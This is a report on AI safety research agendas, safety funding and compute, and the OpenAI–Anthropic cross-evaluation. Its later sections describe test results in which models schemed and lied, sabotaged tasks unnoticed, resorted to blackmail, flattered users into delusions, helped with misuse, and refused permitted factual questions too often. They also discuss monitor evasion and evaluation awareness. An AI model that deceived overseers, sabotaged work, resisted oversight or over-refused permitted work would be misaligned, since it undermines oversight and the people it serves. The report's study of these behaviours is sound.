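The control domain covers monitoring individual systems, tracking how AI spreads through the world, and preparing society for disruption. For very capable systems, Song and colleagues add scalable oversight, weak-to-strong supervision, and methods for catching a model that tries to undermine its monitors. They also want researchers to estimate how likely each promising control strategy is to succeed, which almost nobody can do now.

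### What changed in 2026

Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth domain. In 2025 it was part of control, but they argue that the growing number of incidents shows prevention is not enough. The new domain includes incident reporting, faster repair of software flaws, and screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen.

They also put much more weight on evaluation awareness. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested, and concluded that it could not rely on its own evaluations as evidence of the model's alignment. Bengio and colleagues ask for tests with fewer cues that reveal them as tests, and for secure access that would let third parties detect and neutralise evaluation awareness.

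Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are another priority. Bengio and colleagues estimate that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. Users can remove their safeguards, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. In one experiment, researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data, and the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models that had received safety training afterwards. Methods for erasing knowledge from a finished model have done worse, and the best withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. These results give funders a good reason to spend more on data filtering, but the experiments are expensive and slow, and researchers don't yet know for which capabilities filtering works.

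The 2026 edition also has more on AI agents, with separate sections on building them safely, how they interact with one another, and the infrastructure for identifying them. A companion report lists ten principles for managing their risks, including giving an agent as few permissions as possible and making sure people can interrupt it.

Perhaps the most important addition is research on how AI companies use AI internally. Developers now use it to build new models and to automate safety evaluation and oversight, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people may lose track of how that oversight works. They note that even basic measures of this automation are missing. Researchers could track how work is divided between people and AI, how often an AI subverts its instructions, and whether automated safety research is keeping up with automated capability research. They could also assess how plausible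 and imminent an "intelligence explosion" is, meaning progress too fast for society to manage. A group including Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki addressed that subject in a joint paper in September.

A few topics get less space in the 2026 edition. Metrology no longer has its own heading, though the concern about validity still appears in the discussion of benchmarks. The 2025 edition had a full passage on how to serve a person whose preferences change or contradict one another, while the 2026 edition has only a sentence or so.

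### What they want people to pay for

Bengio and colleagues write that investment in capability continues to outpace investment in safety. They call for more public and private money without saying who should provide it, and neither edition gives an amount. They are more specific about what the money should fund.

The joint agendas most clearly call for AI tools that favour the defenders of computer systems, and for technology that lets organisations repair flaws faster, including in critical infrastructure. They report that new models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, to more than eleven times the previous number. If organisations can't repair flaws nearly as fast as models find them, attackers with similar models will have plenty of time to exploit those flaws.

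Other requests are for infrastructure that no single research team would build for itself, such as secure testing facilities and shared systems for reporting incidents. Bengio and colleagues are interested in hardware that can confirm what computation a company is running without revealing the company's secrets. A company could use such mechanisms to prove that it was keeping a promise.

The joint agendas also identify areas where more science would achieve relatively little. Tools already exist for detecting sexual abuse images of children and labelling AI-generated content, and the main obstacle is that companies have not standardised and adopted them. Established methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. A government that wanted fewer such incidents would do better to pay for or require adoption than to fund another detection algorithm.

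*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2023 preprint published in *Science* in 2024, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors included Hinton, Bengio and five other members of the committee that later drafted the first Singapore list.

Such a target is attractive because it grows with the budget, so safety research would not fall further behind as companies spent more on AI. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety research. If a company spent 10% of its research budget on work that everyone would call safety research, and another 25% on making its products reliable, it could reach 35% by relabelling the reliability work, without doing any new research. Dual-use work such as reinforcement learning from human feedback would be especially easy to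 relabel.

The Singapore Consensus could help to settle which research counts toward a spending target, but not completely. It includes the reliability of AI agents on its list, and notes that unreliability is one of the main things holding back sales of agents, so companies already have a commercial reason to fund that work. A spending target would do more good if it covered only research that a company would otherwise neglect, though auditors would find it hard to establish what a company would have done without the target.

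### The Paris Call and the work on evaluation

Governments and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. Its research content is almost entirely about evaluation. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared tools and methods that keep pace with the models' capabilities. They single out the risks from autonomous or misaligned models and from dangerous misuse, including for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

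They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. This would be valuable because outsiders can currently compare or repeat little of the evidence.

The signatories promise no money for research, and their only mention of "adequate resources" concerns the developers' internal governance. They also don't mention interpretability or scalable oversight. Keeping every research promise in the text would teach them much more about how unsafe a model is, but might still not give them a better method for making it safe.

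The signatories hope to build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from ten members including the United States, the European Union and Japan. The network began in 2024 and completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). At its meeting in Seoul that month, members discussed open questions about how to evaluate agents.

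In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also sets out to list the practices and controls that developers most urgently need. It is doing so because it believes that capability has outpaced several existing practices and that risks now emerge earlier, while a system is still in development. AISI does not intend to impose requirements, but it hopes the practices could later inform formal standards.

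### Where the agendas agree

The table compares the four joint texts. For the 2024 paper it covers the research challenges, leaving aside the recommendations on regulation.

| Topic | *Managing extreme AI risks*, 2024 | Song and colleagues, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Paris Call, Government.nl, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a subject for evaluation |
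| Robustness and red-teaming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared protocols and results |
| Societal resilience | Yes | Part of control | Separate domain | Incident reports and alerts |
| Scalable oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes, with doubts about its value | No |
| Balancing different people's values | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Science of measurement | Not separately | Separate topic | Part of benchmarking | Comparable methods and results |
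| Protecting open-weight models | Not separately | Yes | Separate topic and priority | Names the risk, proposes no research |
| Measuring the automation of AI research | No | No, but tests for the capability | Yes | No |
| Share of budgets for safety | At least one-third | No figure | No figure | No figure |

All four groups want better tests for dangerous capabilities and for loss of control. The scientists' three lists also include work on scalable oversight, interpretability and balancing different people's values, which aims to make systems safer and not just to measure them. The text that governments and companies signed omits this work. Only the 2026 Singapore edition proposes measuring how far AI has taken over AI research, and only the 2024 paper sets a budget target.

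The agreement among the scientists' lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists are not independent. The same people helped to write several of them, and the 2025 committee started from existing agendas. The agreement does show that researchers have a stable view of the field's problems.

### Do the lists rank anything?

Critics can fairly object that a consensus list includes everything and ranks very little, because if a committee circulates a draft to 100 specialists, each has a reason to ask for a mention of their own subject and hardly anyone has a reason to argue for deleting someone else's. For example, the 2026 list includes Bengio's own proposal for a non-agentic guardrail. The proposal may still be a good one, but a funder can learn little from its inclusion about how it compares with the alternatives.

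The 2025 edition largely fits this description. Song and colleagues name promising directions under almost every heading, but a funder who read them all still wouldn't know whether to pay for formal proofs or uplift studies.

The 2026 edition does somewhat better. Bengio and colleagues describe 21 research areas and add a note for policymakers that selects priorities under seven headings, such as cyber misuse and child safety. The note refers to 16 of the areas and leaves out five, including interpretability, truthfulness and quantitative guarantees of safety. This is a ranking of sorts, and the omission of interpretability is surprising because it is one of the first things Amodei would like researchers to work on with the extra time from a slowdown. But the omission is consistent with the main text, where Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear how much practical value studying a model's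 internal mechanisms in detail adds to simpler methods.

The number of policy headings that mention a topic gives a rough idea of the note's emphasis. Monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem appears under six of the seven headings, system evaluations under five, and oversight of highly capable systems under only one, loss of control. But this count gives more weight to topics that are useful against many harms, so someone who thinks loss of control is far worse than the other six harms would reasonably ignore it.

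Bengio and colleagues think that better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months, and that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years. But they describe so many other things as critical, urgent or pressing that these words are of little help in deciding what to do first. They also concede that the contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise the objectives.

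A survey can rank research areas without requiring everyone to agree on the ranking. In 2025 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists how important and tractable 105 research areas were. Forecasting and evaluations of dangerous capabilities ranked high. All four texts in the table also call for tests for dangerous capabilities.

The survey had 53 respondents and covered 105 areas, so small differences in rank mean very little. Any score that combines importance with tractability also favours work with an obvious next step. If each is rated out of five and the two ratings are multiplied, a problem rated 5 for importance and 2 for tractability scores 10, while one rated 4 and 3 scores 12. That ranking makes sense for a funder with a small grant, but less sense for a field that has to solve the harder problem before it can safely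 build the next system.

A funder also needs to know what others already fund. If 20 teams are building cyber evaluations and one is studying whether AI overseers can be trusted, a new grant might well achieve more on the second topic, even if most experts rank it lower. Neither Singapore edition records who is working on what.

The criticism is mostly right about the 2025 edition and about half right about the 2026 one. A bigger problem for rivals who want to cooperate is that even a ranked list would not be a plan, because no item in either edition has an owner, a deadline or a criterion for success.

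### From a heading to a project

Scalable oversight, for example, is a heading that needs much more work before it becomes a project. Bengio and colleagues describe several research directions under it. A weaker overseer could have more computing power than the system it checks, two strong systems could debate each other before a weaker judge, or people could work with a weaker model that they have reason to trust. No experiment could show that scalable oversight as a whole had succeeded or failed.

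A testable version might have a strong model write a program that may contain a hidden security flaw, then give a programmer one hour to review it. Researchers would measure how much more often the programmer finds the flaw with help from a weaker, trusted model than without it, and whether that help becomes less useful as the strong model improves.

To answer this, the partners would need a shared collection of programs that they already know to be flawed or sound. Suppose they prepare 1,600, half of them with a flaw. Experts would plant some of the flaws, and others would be real mistakes by models, because planted flaws may be unusually easy or hard to spot. If each program takes an expert two days to prepare and check, the collection will take 3,200 working days, or around 15 years of one person's work. Sharing that work is a good reason for rivals to cooperate. They could publish half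 of the collection for developing methods and keep the other half secret for the final test, so that no developer could train on it.

The partners would then need a measure of success. They could start with the share of flaws that reviewers find, provided that reviewers raise false alarms on no more than 5% of the sound programs. Without that condition, a reviewer could get a perfect score by calling every program flawed. They could then compare three groups. Let U be the share that unaided programmers find, A the share found with the weaker model's help, and E the share that experts find when they have as long as they like. The fraction of the gap that the help closes is

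G = (A − U) / (E − U).

If hurried, unaided programmers find 60% of the flaws, programmers with help find 78%, and experts with unlimited time find 90%, then G = (78 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.6. The method closes three-fifths of the gap between the unaided programmers and the experts.

A larger collection makes the result more precise. With 400 flawed programs in the secret half, the 78% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A company running the same test alone on 50 flawed programs would have a margin of about 11 points and could easily mistake a mediocre method for a good one.

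The trend in G is more informative than any single value. The partners would repeat the test with each new generation of strong models while keeping the same weaker helper. If G fell from 0.6 to 0.4 and then to 0.2, the method would be failing just where developers most needed it. They could then try oversight in stages, in which each model checks one only slightly stronger than itself. Bengio and colleagues want researchers to quantify the reliability of such chains. This matters because adding stages helps only if each one becomes reliable enough to offset the extra chance of failure. Suppose a single large step works 60% of the time. If failures are independent, three smaller steps that each work 90% of the time would all succeed about 73% of the time, but six even smaller steps at 94% each would all succeed only about 69% of the time.

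The experiment so far assumes that the helper is honest. Nobody can yet verify that an overseeing AI is itself aligned, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a core gap in the research. A third-party evaluator could test the assumption by secretly training some of the helpers to overlook certain flaws. If programmers detected these saboteurs no better than chance, a good value of G with honest helpers would provide little reassurance.

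The work divides fairly naturally. University researchers could build the public half of the collection and devise rules for debate. A government institute could keep the secret half and do the scoring. Each developer would run its own strongest model on its own computers and lend a weaker model to help review programs that a rival's model wrote. A company can't do this last part alone. A helper and a strong model from the same company may have learned from similar data and may miss the same flaws, and comparing that helper with another company's would show how much this matters.

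The project would also be dual-use. Bengio and colleagues warn that better oversight methods could help developers push capability beyond what people can reliably monitor, and that companies can use the word "safety" to justify work with no net safety benefit. The partners should therefore measure whether their method also makes the strong model better at ordinary programming, and agree in advance what they would do if it does.

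At the same time, they should agree on what counts as failure. For instance, they could decide that if G falls below 0.5 for a new model, its developer may no longer rely on this method in a safety case. The exact threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but rivals would agree on one much more easily before any of them knew whose model would fail.

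## How much money, computing power and labour does safety research get?

Three funds that pool contributions from AI developers, governments and philanthropists have raised or offered about $56 million between them for outside safety research. That is very little compared with what companies and public funders would spend if they followed a 2023 call to put a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. A company with a hypothetical $10 billion AI research budget would spend about $3.3 billion, roughly 60 times the three funds' combined total.

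### Three pooled funds

The largest is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. OpenAI, Microsoft and others have since raised the total to £27 million (about $36 million), according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

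AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. If every applicant wanted that much, the requests totalled around £360 million, over 13 times what was available. Many of the rejected proposals were presumably weak, but AISI also turned down 41 it had shortlisted.

The projects draw on mathematics, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. Researchers at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, a procedure that adjusts a model during training. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what sort of model training will produce. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how an AI's behaviour depends on what its designers let it remember or make it forget. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, received a grant to develop Scientist AI, including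 a component that tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it.

Successful applicants to the Alignment Project can also get computing power, for which the UK government announced up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits. The credits let academics run experiments they could not otherwise afford, but nothing close to training a frontier model. The UK AI Security Institute promised to open applications for a second round in summer 2026, but on its *The Alignment Project* website it now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. It expects to offer other academic grants.

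The AI Safety Fund, which is older and smaller, began in October 2023 with just over $10 million from philanthropists and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that in December 2025 the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals. Their projects mostly concern biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors meant to detect an agent's scheming from its outward behaviour alone. The fund had asked for these proposals in late 2024, so applicants waited about a year, during which developers released several new models. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

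In June 2026 a third group of funders offered up to $10 million for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents interact. The funders are Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four topics: realistic test environments such as simulated marketplaces, the science of how groups of agents behave, protocols for establishing agents' identity and reputation, and methods for overseeing whole populations of agents. Most evaluations test one model at a time, so they would miss dangers that arise only when models interact. Grants are capped at either $300,000 or $1 million, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, so the money would cover as few as ten large projects.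 Neither Google DeepMind's announcement nor the Forum's account of its own fund mentions computing credits.

The $10 million grant is about 0.0014% of the roughly $725 billion in capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026. That spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment, and much of the resulting capacity serves customers or goes to other companies. In *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute (computing power) at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers together. The five best-resourced developers combined probably used less than half. The 0.0014% therefore shows how small the grant is beside the industry, but does not measure what share of research goes to safety.

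One philanthropic grant is now far larger than all three pooled funds combined. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has promised $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation whose founders include members of AISI's alignment team. Resolution explains in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Resolution will pay well above academic rates, though it won't match the shares that frontier developers offer. It plans no large training runs, so the grant won't allow it to test its ideas on frontier models it has trained itself.

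### What developers spend on their own safety research

Developers probably spend much more on safety internally than they give away, but they disclose very little about this spending. Anthropic published the most useful figures in September 2026. In the week of 13–20 July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what the company counted as safety work.

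Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, by Soni, reports that the company counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. This rule is good because it removes much of the temptation to relabel dual-use research as safety work. Compute is an imperfect measure of effort, since a team that spends a month thinking about how a model might deceive its overseers uses almost none, while a single training run uses a great deal. A company could therefore devote a third of its research budget to safety and still report a much lower share of compute for safety.

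Even so, 6% is low for a company that regards safety as its reason for existing, and the figure covers only one week and no outsider has audited it yet. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such metrics from inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says the company would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. Anthropic would like other developers to publish similar measurements, but Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that they have no standard method for doing so.

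OpenAI is vaguer. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced its gift to the Alignment Project, it writes that it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research but gives no amount. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, the company plans to bear the extra 20% in computing costs from its monitoring system rather than bill customers for it. That is spending on safety, but it pays for running a safeguard, not for research into better ones.

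People can easily confuse this with an older promise of the same size. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research. Within a year both had left and the team no longer existed, as Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* recounts. Outsiders have little reason to trust a promise of this kind if they can't see how the company allocates its compute from month to month.

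For the same Mint column, a Bloomberg Opinion writer asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to count safety staff by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public material, after the developers declined to provide numbers. Glass.ai identified 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Musk's AI company, or about 3.4%.

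The method is crude and could overcount or undercount. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who report software bugs for a reward, but it would have missed staff whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that it spreads safety work across its main teams and that the count of 119 for its own staff leaves out many people whose job is to reduce risk. This is plausible, but none of the three companies gave a better number. Even if the true total were three times as high, it would be only about a tenth of the workforce.

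### Where more computing power could come from

Some proposals for pacing AI development would require companies to move compute into safety research. A regulator would first need to know how companies use their compute now. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that each company log every job it runs, including its chip-hours, type of work, user, model and data, and then publish totals by category. In the paper's example, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it.

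They concede that the basic version of this scheme would be unreliable if companies were under pressure to cheat, but they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, the error would be as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported. Auditors could then confirm a big shift away from capability research but would struggle to tell whether a company had doubled its safety work or done none.

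A regulator would also need a definition of capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want one that still works when companies redescribe their projects to get around it. The simplest definition would count everything a company does as capability work, but they reject it because companies could then not use their freed compute for safety research. They would still much rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than let capability research through as safety. The exemption for safety work is hard to police, and dropping it would make the rule easier to apply.

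*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety must come from the other two. If the company takes it from customers, their service gets worse for a while but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it takes it from capability research, safety researchers gain time as well as compute, but customers wait longer for better models. In this model, if customers' services would become much better once the company finished developing its most advanced systems, customers would lose a lot from delay, and the compute should come from their share. Otherwise, some of it should come from capability research too.

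In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research, most of it early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers the probability by no more than one additional percentage point. This suggests that companies could reduce the risk a lot without slowing down, which they would like, but the result depends on how efficiently safety researchers turn compute into useful knowledge, and there is little evidence for estimating that. If researchers run out of good ideas or trustworthy results before they run out of chips, the extra compute achieves much less and time becomes more valuable.

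The think tank IFP prefers a conditional rule. Companies would carry on as now until automated AI research passed a threshold of severe risk. They would then have incentives to move resources from the risky work into serving customers or research that makes further automation safer. This would cost less if the danger never materialised, but companies would be building up safety research at the last moment, when experienced people would be hardest to find.

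### AI systems as research labour

If there are too few safety researchers, AI might make up the shortfall. Anthropic rates AI's role in its AI research on a scale from AL0 (no role) to AL5 (fully autonomous). By Anthropic's own rating of its model, Claude "led" 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people overseeing it.

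Anthropic's compute figures suggest that safety research relies more on AI labour than other research does. Safety accounted for 6% of all its research compute but 12% of the compute that AI agents directed. If the research total includes the compute directed by agents, they direct twice as large a share of safety compute as of research compute overall. One possible reason is that safety researchers run many small experiments, which are easy to delegate, while the largest training runs count as capability work. Whatever the reason, the quality of AI's research matters at least as much for safety as for capability.

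Gan's paper is a small example of a researcher and an AI dividing the work well. Claude helped derive and check the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft. Gan checked all the output and takes responsibility for it. The problem was well defined, and one person could still follow every step.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious study of automated alignment researchers. The study gave them ten target failures to fix and compared them with 28 people on seven of these. Choosing the failures in advance makes the work easier to score because the goal is clear. Much alignment research has no such predefined target, and the hard part is often noticing a failure that nobody has named or realising that an experiment measures the wrong thing.

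In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may be hard on someone else's answer to their own question. Still, the results suggest that AI can already carry out experiments it can't yet design or interpret well enough to satisfy a specialist.

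If so, checking may become the scarce resource. Suppose that checking takes a fraction c of the time needed for a research project, and that AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / [c + (1 − c)/k].

If checking takes a fifth of a project's time and AI does the rest ten times faster, the project goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI does the rest a hundred times faster, the speedup rises only to about 4.8, and it can never exceed 5. Near that limit, a funder would get more from an extra reviewer than from more AI labour.

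Checking also has to become more accurate as the number of results grows. If agents produce 1,000 findings and only 100 are sound, a reviewer who accepts 90% of the sound findings and 10% of the flawed ones would accept 90 of each. Half of the accepted findings would then be flawed. To reduce that share to about 9%, the reviewer would have to accept only 1% of the flawed findings. Accepting flawed findings would be especially dangerous in alignment research, because a developer might rely on a flawed method in a safety case and discover the mistake only after training a stronger model.

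Anthropic already has to limit how much of its agents' conduct people review. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Automated monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of these decisions, or at least 21,000. About 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. This system checks for unsafe actions, but an agent can act safely and still draw the wrong conclusion from its data. Reviewing the research itself would take people much more time.

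Resolution hopes to reduce this burden by using mathematical theory to filter what its AI systems produce, on the grounds that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A computer can check a formal proof, and a false proof fails however persuasively an AI presents it, so the filter does not get weaker as the AI gets smarter. But a valid proof about an idealised model reveals little about a real one unless the assumptions hold, and people have to judge whether they do. Theory would therefore move some of the checking from results to assumptions, of which there are fewer.

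### Is research that developers pay for independent?

Outside researchers are supposed to check the developers' work, but many of them depend on the developers for money, computing credits or access to models. Even if nobody asks them to, they may avoid questions that would embarrass a funder. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, writes that companies also hire the people best placed to criticise them. Median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Access may be even more tempting than pay, since only insiders can study the newest systems closely.

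OpenAI answers that its gift to the Alignment Project did not create or influence the selection process and only allowed more vetted projects to be funded. It argues that outsiders are most useful when they pursue ideas unlike its own, in case today's dominant methods stop working. The fund's structure supports this defence, since OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money, its rivals also contributed, and a government institute ran the competition with expert reviewers and a moderation board. The range of topics is also some evidence for it, because a company buying research for its own convenience would probably not choose so much theory.

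The separation is incomplete. The project's UK AI Security Institute page lists advisers on its research focus. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* mentions that one of them, Zico Kolter, also sits on OpenAI's board. Bengio is another adviser, and his non-profit is a grantee. Neither fact shows that anyone influenced an award, and a small field will always have such overlaps, but they are a good reason for a fund to publish its conflict-of-interest rules.

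The worry applies more strongly to the AI Safety Fund. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, administered it at first, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so an organisation founded by four AI companies now manages grants for research that includes independent evaluations of their models. The individual projects may well be excellent, but the fund has lost its clearest safeguard, which was having an outside administrator.

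Computing credits also create dependence. In August 2026, Thinking Machines offered grants of up to $50,000 in credits on its own platform for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Such credits are useful, especially to students, but researchers can't use them to study systems the donor doesn't offer. Cash, or credits from a cloud company that doesn't choose the model, would give researchers more freedom to choose what they study.

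Philanthropy avoids some of these problems. Resolution takes no money from developers, although it depends for now on a single funder. It thinks a great deal of new philanthropic money may soon come from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market flotation. Researchers paid from that money might never deal with either company, but their funding would still rise and fall with the value of the companies' shares.

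## What have rival developers already done together?

Developers can also check one another's work directly. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other was already selling, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2025) reported on its tests of Claude and called the project the first major exercise of its kind between laboratories.

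### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Each company tested the other's models through an API, an interface for connecting software to a model. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own models, because they would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore apply to the models rather than the finished products, and a ChatGPT user might never have received some of the answers that Anthropic's testers did.

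Anthropic did most of its testing with an AI auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Starting from 250 prompts, the auditor invented situations, played the user and kept each conversation going for dozens of turns. Claude then scored the transcripts, nearly always without being told which model had produced them. The misuse scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

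GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including some about violent crime, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most cautious. o3's caution also led it to refuse inappropriately in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

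The auditor also looked for sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. Every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree. In the worst cases, most often with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, a model came to encourage a simulated user's apparent delusions. The models generally pushed back at first and suggested that the user seek help, but gave way after a few turns. Single-question tests would have missed this. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic was still warning about single-prompt tests in a November 2026 paper.

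Anthropic tested for hidden sabotage with SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces in which a model has to complete a main task and a harmful side task without another AI noticing the second. The Claude models succeeded at subtle sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. But they were also better at the main tasks, so Bowman and colleagues divided each model's success rate on the side tasks by its success rate on the main tasks. If one model completes 60% of the main tasks and 12% of the side tasks, and another completes 30% and 6%, both have a ratio of 0.2. The first is more dangerous, but only because it is more competent overall. On this measure, most of the gap between the companies' models disappeared, and no model succeeded at sabotage often enough to cause the testers acute concern.

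OpenAI used a more varied set of tests. Claude did very well at following its developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test of whether a model would reveal a secret password, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. Claude did somewhat worse on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training.

On factual questions, with web search switched off, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more questions but also got far more wrong. The answers Claude did give could still be unreliable. On questions about music and entertainment, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the time, and only a quarter of its answers were right.

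OpenAI's last group of tests measured scheming. It used 13 scenarios, designed with Apollo Research, that put a model's goals in conflict, and ran each one 100 times per model to see whether the model would misbehave and then lie about it. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest average rates, and the two companies' models barely differed overall. Because an average can hide differences between scenarios, OpenAI also counted the scenarios in which each model's rate was zero or very low. A model that schemes every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 has the same 7.7% average as one that schemes 7.7% of the time in all 13.

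| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming |
| Main method | Long conversations led by an AI auditor | Prepared prompts and 13 agent scenarios |
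| Claude's extended reasoning | Off in the main audit | On in most tests |
| Main concern about the rival | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse | Claude refused too many factual questions |

### Why the scores are hard to compare

The two companies tested Claude in different modes, so readers can't simply combine their results, even for Claude Opus 4 alone. Comparing the companies' models is harder still. Anthropic ran its main audit with software built for Claude, which passed commands to tools as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. This is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. The software also could not preserve the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini from one turn to the next, which may have made them look less capable of sabotage than they were.

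Tests also tend to be hardest on the models that their designers had in mind. OpenAI's testers found many of their prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, then reused them on Claude. Claude's good results on conflicting instructions are unsurprising, because nobody had searched for Claude's particular weak points. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios had the opposite bias, since Anthropic built them around Claude's known problems. Anthropic had to modify them for o3 and o4-mini, which then resorted to blackmail in 9% and 1% of samples. Those figures are not comparable with the results for the other models.

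Errors in automatic grading were another problem. OpenAI's jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions in about 20 versions each, or roughly 1,200 attempts, and based the score on the worst tenth. If a model answered all 1,200 safely but the grader wrongly marked 5% of the answers as fully harmful, those 60 mistakes would make up half of the worst 120, and the model would score about 0.5 out of 1. Something like this seems to have happened to Claude. When OpenAI's staff read the transcripts, they concluded that most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini came from grader errors.

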